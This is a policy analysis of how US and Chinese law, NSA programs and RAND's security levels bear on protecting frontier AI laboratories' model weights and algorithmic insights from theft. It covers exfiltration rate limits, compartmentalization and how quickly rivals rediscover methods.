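Since the government cannot classify most of what a laboratory knows, trade secret law is the laboratory's main legal protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means.

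Reasonable measures need not be perfect. In a 1970 case, a rival's photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The court ruled for DuPont because putting a roof over the unfinished plant to prevent this would have been an enormous expense. In a 1991 case about drawings of printing-press parts, Judge Richard Posner treated reasonableness as a question of costs and benefits. Extra security costs money and makes work harder, so a company does not have to lock up everything it owns.

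Courts look for things like confidentiality agreements, restricted access and clear markings. A company that sues also has to specify what the secret is, which is difficult if it has marked its training recipe and trivial documents alike as "confidential". The law therefore gives companies a reason to decide much of what to protect in advance. A laboratory could list its most valuable techniques, record who can see each one, and tell those people that the techniques are secret.

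Trade secret law sets a much lower standard than stopping spies. Measures that satisfy a judge might amount to ISL2, which is enough to stop an individual hacker but not an intelligence service. The law also allows rivals to discover the same technique independently. It mostly works after a theft, through lawsuits and prosecutions, which may deter an employee who lives in California but are unlikely to deter a foreign government. Because the law protects a company's commercial interest, it does not require the company to guard a dangerous technique that it would rather give away.

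### How China's rules differ

Chinese law has no equivalent of the US ownership condition. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, that the authorities have designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The subjects it lists include science and technology. Secrecy normally lasts up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the level. Chinese officials would therefore have a more direct legal route than American officials to protect a private company's training method, although the method would still need a formal designation.

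China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology and several other AI technologies to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to transfer the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, so Beijing could keep the most valuable part of the business out of a sale made under US pressure.

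China does not seem to use these powers on every valuable AI system. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, along with papers describing many of its methods. The government evidently either saw more benefit than harm in letting companies share such work or did not try to stop them.

### Asking the NSA to draw up the list

US lawmakers have tried to help companies choose what to protect without taking control of it. In June 2025 four members of the House, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would have required the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks, to write an "AI Security Playbook" and identify the components or information that would "meaningfully contribute" to a thief's progress in developing advanced AI. Senator Todd Young introduced a similar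 bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025).

The House bill had not moved beyond committee by about November, according to congress.wiki (2025). The following month, Congress put a shorter version into the annual defence act. The legislation database AGORA reproduces that version in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601, now law |
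|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA must identify | Components or information that would "meaningfully contribute" to a thief's progress | Parts of the AI supply chain that would "meaningfully contribute" to a thief's ability to build advanced AI, or would help sabotage | Parts of the supply chain, development or product lifecycle that "would contribute" to an adversary's progress, or would help sabotage |
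| Training know-how | Named as something to assess | Appears in the definition of theft | Not named |
| Staff vetting | Part of a study of a government-run project | Part of the guidance | Not named |
| Contact with AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | Not required |
| Public version | Required | Required | NSA may choose classified or unclassified form |

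Removing the word "meaningfully" makes the law less useful for setting priorities. A public textbook on machine learning would contribute to an adversary's progress, and so would a stolen training recipe. The original wording would have required the NSA to separate things that make a real difference from things that merely help. The NSA can still do this under the final law, and it would be sensible to, but the law doesn't require it.

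Another provision of the House bill, which did not survive, would have had the NSA work out which levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement. The NSA would also have described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI "in a highly secure governmental environment", including how to protect weights, clear staff and catch spies. Such a project would meet the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526, because the government would own or control the resulting recipe and could classify it. The bill stated that this part of the study would not authorise any regulation, so it would only have produced a plan.

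The law gives the job to the NSA's AI Security Center, which Congress had written into statute the year before (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The NSA has since renamed it the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, and the center's page describes its task as protecting training data, models, their abilities and their whole lifecycle from attack, theft and damage. That covers nearly everything a laboratory has, so the page is not much help to a company deciding what to protect first.

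### A voluntary system with unpublished rules

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) gives the NSA a more active role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), government agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and use them to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers are supposed to let the government examine such a model for 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not create a formal licence.

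This process ranks models by what they can do, which could help a laboratory decide which models' weights should get the strongest protection. But it was designed mainly for decisions about release, and its tests are classified, so a company might learn that its model is dangerous while most of the people guarding it are not allowed to know why. A related presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, deals more directly with theft. It instructs the NSA and other agencies to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, testing defences together and providing technical support.

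The voluntary system seems less voluntary than it looks. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) and pointed to the institutions it sets up. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models was in some ways like a secret regulatory regime.

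Outsiders will find the arrangement hard to check because the government has kept so much of it private. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Lawmakers were already criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" that month (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In mid-October, the framework for frontier models was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

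### The NSA and private cryptography research

The government's boldest attempt to influence private AI research came after AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its two anonymous sources, in the version carried by Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also described rules that the agency was considering:

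- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The ownership condition is an obstacle to the proposals. Clearances normally control access to information the government has classified, and the government cannot ordinarily classify a private company's mathematical discovery. The NSA could ask the laboratories to sign contracts that bring the work under government control, or Congress could pass a new law. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

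The NSA disputed the impression that it was holding AI back. On 8 December it announced that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but was helping companies against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It named the spies' targets as "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). However, it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). Its denial therefore does not settle much, because cryptography research could be paused while work in other fields continued at full speed.

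### Should the state be involved in the choice?

The main reason for government involvement is that companies don't account for harm to outsiders when they set their own security budgets. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security, argues along these lines that the US government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Its proposals are for the president, who can direct the intelligence agencies without waiting for Congress.

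An intelligence agency may also know which laboratories a foreign service is targeting and what it is looking for. The ranking methods need this information, and a company would otherwise have to guess it. But in July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). This could be a reason to give the agencies more to do, or to doubt that they would do it well.

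Some people in the industry accept a government role in certain fields. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His argument is about code-breaking, where the government has long had its own secrets, and it doesn't obviously extend to a better way of training chatbots.

Industry figures and independent experts object that controls on cryptography research would themselves damage national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, adding, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His argument is convincing if foreign laboratories are close behind. If they are a year or more behind, a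 pause could still allow time to replace the weak cryptography, even though it would not keep the secret forever.

The pause also lost Anthropic nearly two months of work, according to one of Reuters' sources, who compared this with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison exaggerates the loss, since Anthropic stopped only one kind of research and the 90 days refers to models in general. But a security delay could quickly use up a lead if it spread to the rest of a laboratory.

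A clearance rule would probably affect foreign staff most. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and they would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to US staff. Reuters' other source said that some cryptographers who are not American could lose access to their own work if it were classified. Classification would then keep the person who best understands a discovery from working on it.

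Sharing secrets with the government also creates another place to steal them from. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for security clearances, from its personnel office. Agencies could reduce this risk by inspecting models at the laboratory and taking away only their conclusions.

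This also gives one agency a lot of power. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so if it learned early of a new weakness, it could either warn everybody who relies on the broken system or keep quiet and use the weakness to spy. In December 2026 it did issue a public warning, and sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei, who considered the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". But a company that disagreed with an informal request would have nowhere obvious to appeal. Executive Order 13526 at least lets people who hold classified information formally challenge its status, protects them from retribution, and provides for review by an impartial official or panel.

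## Should model weights come first?

US law mostly lets AI laboratories decide what to protect first. In a 2024 study, RAND argued for concentrating on the model weights, and lawmakers and the leading companies have since done much the same in their published rules. The argument for this is partly that the weights are valuable and partly that guarding them is practical.

The weights are so valuable because, as RAND points out, they combine the results of all the data, computing power and improved methods that went into the model, ready for a thief to use.

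The weights are also easier to guard than most of a laboratory's other secrets. The file is often terabytes in size, so a thief needs time to copy it and may attract attention. Few people need to read it directly, because most work can go through software that runs the model without revealing the weights. The architecture is harder to guard because many researchers and engineers need to know it, and any of them could memorise it.

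The strength of this practical argument depends on the thief. In the budget model described earlier, the difficulty of protecting insights justified spending more on the weights only if the thief would take everything. A spy service inside the network is closer to that kind of thief, so the argument applies fairly well to the attackers that worry governments most.

### How RAND reached its conclusions

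RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the full report in 2024. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies and six in national security jobs in government. The researchers collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and storming the building, and looked for real cases of each. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each level of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that had prepared only for criminals might never have considered them.

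RAND concluded that no laboratory could yet reach WSL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the measures for WSL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's lists of measures for the top two levels are a compromise between these views, so they deserve less confidence than the lists for the bottom two.

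### How to guard a very large file

Every copy of the weights is another chance for them to leak. RAND cites two leaks of leading models, both after the developer had given copies to people outside the company. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer leaked a model made by the French company Mistral.

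At WSL3, RAND wants a laboratory to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places and to stop researchers from making their own copies. It also suggests limits on who can do what:

- Up to 100 people may run their own code on a server that holds the weights but sends out very little data.
- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.
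- Up to 20 may make copies.

Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. A spy service that bribes or threatens one employee would still need the help of another.

Some of the experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The rules could also hinder safety research. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) give users full access to the weights, which the rules would forbid.

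A laboratory can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A byte is eight bits, so copying a file of S bytes over a connection that carries r bits per second takes:

time = 8S / r

Copying a 2-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. One of RAND's examples is much stricter, with a server that sends out only 400 kilobytes an hour.

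| Outgoing speed | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) | One page of notes (3 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Almost instant |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | About 570 years | About 140 years | 27 seconds |

A slow exit protects a large file well, but it does nothing for a one-page description of a training method.

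The table includes the compressed copy because a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a four-bit version can still perform fairly well. Mistral's leaked model was a compressed version. Part of a model may also be useful without the rest, so RAND advises laboratories to assume the file is effectively a tenth of its real size or less. At a tenth of the size, the 185 days become 18.5.

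For WSL4, RAND suggests limiting all continuous outgoing connections combined to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, and enforcing the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. A thief would need two years to take a copy a tenth of the full size. One year's allowance would carry about 33 million pages of text.

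A limit on total output matters more than a limit on each person's output. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One dishonest researcher could then take only 12 gigabytes a year, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600, which is more than the whole compressed copy, unless a separate cap limited the total.

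Some of RAND's experts called these limits on outgoing data incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work. The limits don't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, so a laboratory still needs guards and searches. Anthropic has tried at least a version of the idea. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stronger protections that include controls on outgoing data and two-person approval.

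### What laws and companies promise

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, now gives priority to protecting model weights in its security clause (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). So do the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of them sets a separate security goal for algorithmic insights.

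| Rule or policy | What it asks for | Attackers it covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published account of how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" | Insiders and outsiders ("internal or external parties") | None by name, but it sets no level of attacker to withstand |
| EU code of practice | A stated security goal and measures that meet it | "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" | States, if the company doesn't expect them |
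| Anthropic, May 2025 standard | Weights "highly protected against non-state attackers" | Criminals, industrial spies, ordinary insiders | States that target the company, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, level 4 for models that could automate it | Attackers up to the matching RAND level | Attackers above that level |
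| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | "Security controls meeting High standard" for models with high capability | No RAND level given | Not specified |

SB 53 applies this clause to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow the practices they publish, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't specify how strong those practices must be. It "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly. A company that promised to stop only amateur attackers, and did so, would probably comply.

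The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is firmer than SB 53 because a company that signs it has to plan for insiders and non-state attackers. Its specific measures concern unreleased model parameters, or weights. It exempts any model less capable than one anybody can already download.

Anthropic's May 2025 standard had the narrowest definition of an insider. The test in Anthropic's policy at the time was about "non-state attackers", and the company amended it that month to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting help with weapons, that this was more likely to happen through bypassing the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This overlooks that a single employee who put the stolen weights online would give everyone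 a model without safeguards.

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve those protections, but it has changed its approach to stronger attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Once models can automate AI research, it recommends security roughly equivalent to WSL4 for every frontier developer. Anthropic's own plan for that point is to complete ambitious security research projects and keep thorough records of its AI development. It doesn't promise to reach WSL4 alone, because it fears that if one company paused to improve its safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

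This leaves little time. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, says the company's systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The company aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its broadest set of security improvements by its target date of July 2027.

Companies do guard their methods, even if they don't promise the public any particular level of protection. Anthropic's policy history (2026) includes a 2024 plan to divide staff access to training techniques by role. In July 2026 the company stopped guaranteeing fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, partly because some of the information was too sensitive. It now guarantees them to at least 200 people.

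These rules probably leave algorithms out because lawmakers and companies wrote them mainly to prevent catastrophes. A stolen model could help someone cause a catastrophe straight away, while a stolen algorithm mostly helps a rival catch up. That is a serious loss for a country that wants to stay ahead, but safety frameworks aren't meant to prevent it. The rules are therefore poor evidence that weights matter more than algorithms to national security in general.

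### How long a stolen model stays valuable

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If a thief could get a nearly as good model for free by waiting, the weights of closed models may not deserve the strongest protection.

Suppose an equally good open model appears 90 days after a closed one. A thief who starts copying the closed model on its first day at 1 gigabit per second gets almost the full 90 days of advantage. At 1 megabit per second, the compressed copy takes 46 days, which leaves a lead of 44 days, and the full file arrives about three months after the open model. The short life of a model therefore weakens the case for protecting it forever, but it makes limiting how fast data can leave more useful, because the defence has to hold only until others catch up.

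The thief's lead is sometimes longer than the gap. Laboratories use models internally before releasing them, and a thief who steals one at that stage also gains the months before release. An intruder who stays in the network could take each new model as it appears and never fall behind.

Even a short lead can do lasting damage. A thief with a three-month head start on a model like Claude Mythos could exploit the software flaws the model found before defenders had fixed them. But secrecy becomes less valuable once a comparable open model exists. A laboratory should then be able to move its strongest protection to a newer model, as the exemption in the EU code would allow, unless the old weights still reveal techniques the laboratory wants to hide.

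Thiergart (2025) argues in *Security* that if a rival state caught up completely, it would have less reason to steal the weights but more reason to sabotage them. Once AI does much of AI research, progress could speed up so quickly that a laboratory that lost weeks or months to sabotage might never recover. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people who want American laboratories to have the option of deploying level 5 security, admits that nobody knows how long a delay would have to last to be decisive. The argument does show that some protections for weights would still be useful even if secrecy no longer mattered. Access limits and two-person approval make tampering harder, while a limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to prevent it.

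### Models that customers have to reach

A laboratory can lock up a model that nobody uses, but it has to connect a commercial model to the internet. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect a model and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Nevo contrasted weights with cryptographic keys. After decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, but no one has similar assurance about a model. Distillation remains a risk even if the weights file is safe.

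Limiting how fast data can leave is hard to combine with running a busy service. If 100,000 people are using a chatbot at once, and each receives 100 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, the replies add up to 40 megabytes a second, which equals the size of a 2-terabyte model every 14 hours. The service would use up RAND's allowance of 5% a year in about 42 minutes. Splitting the work among many servers, each with its own copy and its own limit, would help only a little, since a limit of 25 kilobits per second is enough for about eight such users per server.

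The laboratory therefore has to check what leaves the servers as well as how much. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outgoing replies come from a particular set of weights. The company developed it to detect tampering, but a check like this might also make it harder for an intruder to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, would help against an intruder who gets onto the server. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024.

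It isn't clear how far a laboratory can isolate a model and still sell it. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security. Thiergart lists it as an open question whether a laboratory at level 5 could keep serving customers at all.

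These problems are much smaller for models that are not yet on sale. RAND's design for WSL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, and Nevo expects the strictest rules to affect only small groups working directly on the frontier models. A laboratory could therefore give a model its strongest protection before release, which is also when a thief would gain the longest lead. But it would then have to accept more risk on release day or delay the release until it could serve the model more safely.

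### Weights first, algorithms soon after

Some AI safety researchers think model weights should have the highest level of security by the time AI makes AI research about ten times faster, and algorithmic insights soon afterwards. They would give the same protection to the use of models inside the company, because an intruder who can run a model on the company's own computers doesn't need to steal the weights.

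There are good reasons to protect weights first. A stolen model is dangerous immediately, and planners already know roughly which measures protect a large file. Some of those measures, such as better login systems, monitoring and staff vetting, also protect code and documents, so securing weights starts to protect algorithmic insights too. But limiting how fast data can leave the network doesn't protect these insights the way it protects weights. Thiergart says algorithmic secrets are even harder to secure than weights, since a secret can be a couple of lines of code.

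The plan's weakness is that the weights may never reach the top level. RAND expected some of the work to take years, and some of its experts doubted that anything could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. A laboratory that waited for WSL5 before doing much to protect its insights could leave them exposed for years, including the years when AI research speeds up most.

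It would be safer to raise protection for the weights and the insights together, keeping the weights about a level ahead. RAND generally advises organisations to finish one level before investing in the next, but to start early on measures that take a long time to build. This would mean bringing the weights to WSL3 while the insights reach ISL2, then starting on the isolated systems required for WSL4 while tightening access to the most valuable methods.

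## Can key algorithms be kept secret?

A laboratory can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are harder to confine because researchers need to read, discuss and change them every day. In a RAND report published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a laboratory can make its methods much harder to steal but may never isolate them completely. Whether it should try depends largely on how soon rivals would work out the same methods themselves.

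### What makes an insight hard to guard

A stolen algorithmic insight is usually of little use to a thief without a data centre. Insights that improve a finished model, through further training or better ways of running it, are exceptions because they often need little computing power. A small group could apply one to a model it had downloaded for free, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that these techniques might need particular attention.

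RAND's report also lists six traits of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief wants it. The table applies these traits to two invented examples. One is a single-line change to the formula that adjusts a model's weights during training. The other is a data pipeline, the software that gathers, filters and rewrites the text a model learns from.

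| Trait | What it means | One-line training trick | Large data pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much a thief has to take | One sentence, easy to memorise | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | Anyone who works on the training code | Dozens of engineers, though most need only their own part |
| Medium | Where it exists | Code, chat messages, memory | Mostly code and servers |
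| Observability | What outsiders can infer from the product | Almost nothing | A little, since a model's strengths reflect its data |
| Transferability | How easily it works elsewhere | High, if it works on most models | Moderate, since the thief also needs raw data and computers |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | Unpredictable, since a rival could try the same change tomorrow | Probably longer, since a rival has to rebuild it piece by piece |

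An algorithmic trick is harder to guard than a pipeline in almost every way. A limit on outgoing data would slow down someone stealing the pipeline, but a researcher could explain the trick in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

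### How RAND studied the problem

Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants judged which ways of stealing an insight were feasible for each level of attacker, and which defences would work. The researchers turned these yes-or-no votes into scores and compared them to find where a draft security level was too weak or too strong.

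The final list has 44 attack routes in nine categories, including software break-ins, stolen logins, human spying, surveillance, physical intrusion and compromised suppliers. RAND's study of model weights already covered 38 of them. The six new ones matter mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or letting someone see it.

The experts worried most about human spying and careless talk, which technical controls can't prevent on their own. They also thought that even an amateur could use several of the routes, because these rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The laboratory's own AI tools are another risk. A coding assistant that can read every team's code might reveal one team's secrets to another, so access rules have to cover AI systems as well as staff.

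Four of the panel's participants listed expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human spying, but only one in AI research. The study is therefore probably more reliable on how thieves get in than on how much the defences would hinder researchers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also deliberately don't specify which insights a laboratory should protect, because that depends on factors such as how dangerous an insight is and how likely others are to discover it. They don't rank the measures within each level either.

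### One question at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary AI company. Its training team has a recipe that needs much less computing than competitors' recipes to reach the same ability. Dr Chen, on the data team, is deciding which data to prioritise and needs to know only how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

Suppose an employee at a company with no real controls asks a colleague for the details of a key algorithm. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the first employee downloads it to a laptop. An intruder who gets into that laptop, or into the account of anyone in the channel, now has a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company has no record of who took it.

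In a similar case at OpenAI, the New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If that was correct, one person could get details of a leading laboratory's methods without access to its weights. It isn't publicly known how valuable the details were or whether anybody used them.

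At ISL1, the imaginary company has secure logins, encrypted messages and central storage, but any employee can still open any team's files. Chen reads the full recipe in the training team's files. ISL1 barely hinders the work, but an intruder needs only one employee's login to open every team's files.

ISL2 adds an informal rule that teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. Chen asks a manager, who passes the request to the head of the training team. The head sends Chen a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An intruder using Chen's account gets the summary and the data team's own files, but not the recipe. Chen loses some time and can't see what the summary left out.

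At ISL3 the company divides its secrets into compartments, each open only to a named list of people. The training team's compartment is ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE has to approve Chen's request, and a researcher with access then writes a summary that omits the recipe's techniques and settings. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT. An intruder who takes over all of SUMMIT's computers gets only the summary of ALPINE's recipe, and a spy who keeps requesting material from other compartments is likely to attract attention. The company also bans personal devices and removable storage for AI research, so staff will notice the restrictions in their daily work.

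ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys. Even an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server could not read anything stored in ALPINE. Two people in ALPINE must approve Chen's request for the summary, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. Any document Chen writes using the summary inherits its restrictions. The only AI coding assistants researchers can use are ones that run on local machines, and the systems that handle the insights have no connection to outside networks.

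At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. The request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it to a handover point on a storage device. A spy service would need a separate operation against each compartment. But nobody can work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, which is a serious problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

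The example favours compartments because Chen knows exactly what to ask. Researchers also make progress by noticing connections that nobody asked about, and a summary written to answer one question is unlikely to help with that. A spy who already works in ALPINE could learn the whole recipe at any of the five levels, and compartments mainly limit how much else that spy can take.

### What the experts disagreed about

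The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against a state.

Security measures that would hurt productivity were the most controversial. Supporters of strong security and those worried about productivity generally agreed that such measures would be disruptive and that stopping a state would require them. They disagreed over whether a particular laboratory's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

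RAND didn't measure how much each level slows research, so this disagreement is hard to settle. A laboratory could measure the effect fairly cheaply by putting one project under ISL3 rules for a few months and comparing its progress with that of similar projects.

### How soon others find the same method

Secrecy gives a laboratory an advantage only until somebody else finds the method or a better one. In known cases, that has taken from months to many years.

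| Secret | First holder | Matched by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of public-key encryption now called RSA | Clifford Cocks at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, 1973 | Three researchers at MIT, 1977 | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Two Israeli researchers, who published it in 1990 | About 16 years |
| The recipe for GPT-4 | OpenAI, which released the model in March 2023 | Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus performed about as well in March 2024 | About 1 year |
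| Training a model to reason at length before it answers | OpenAI, which released o1-preview in September 2024 | DeepSeek, whose R1 paper appeared in January 2025 | About 4 months |

The two older secrets probably lasted longer because few people outside governments and large companies worked on cryptography in the 1970s. Thousands of researchers now work on language models, and many are trying to solve the same problems.

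The most recent and most relevant case is OpenAI's first reasoning models, which the research group Epoch AI dates to September 2024. OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid the models' raw reasoning from users. But anybody could see that the models took longer over hard questions and answered them better, so rivals could tell that the approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model within about ten weeks, and its paper of 22 January 2025 described a working method that anyone could use.

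Outsiders can't tell how closely DeepSeek's method resembles OpenAI's. OpenAI had also been working on its method for some time before the release, so it kept the secret for longer than four months. This suggests that secrecy is most useful before a product shows that something new is possible.

Rivals seem to be catching up faster. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compared models on a set of benchmarks and found that in each generation, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. It concluded that "nothing stays secret forever". However, the comparison measures how soon rivals reach the same performance, which they may do by different methods.

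Researchers outside the leading laboratories also find useful tricks. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight chips. One contribution, an improved training formula called Muon, has since been used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, four recent contributions to the contest had been credited to AI agents. METR cautions that the agents may have seen the relevant ideas in their training data. But if agents can search for such tricks cheaply, a one-line trick will probably stay secret for less time.

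These cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is, because the table can't include a method that no rival has matched and its owner has never mentioned.

### How much a head start is worth

The value of a stolen method depends on how quickly methods improve. The usual estimate, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, is that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months. They calculated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

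Later researchers have estimated algorithmic progress in several ways. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the total by testing individual innovations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) inferred it from models' test scores. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gave an informal estimate that includes improvements made after a model's first training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which reviewed the earlier estimates, also includes those improvements.

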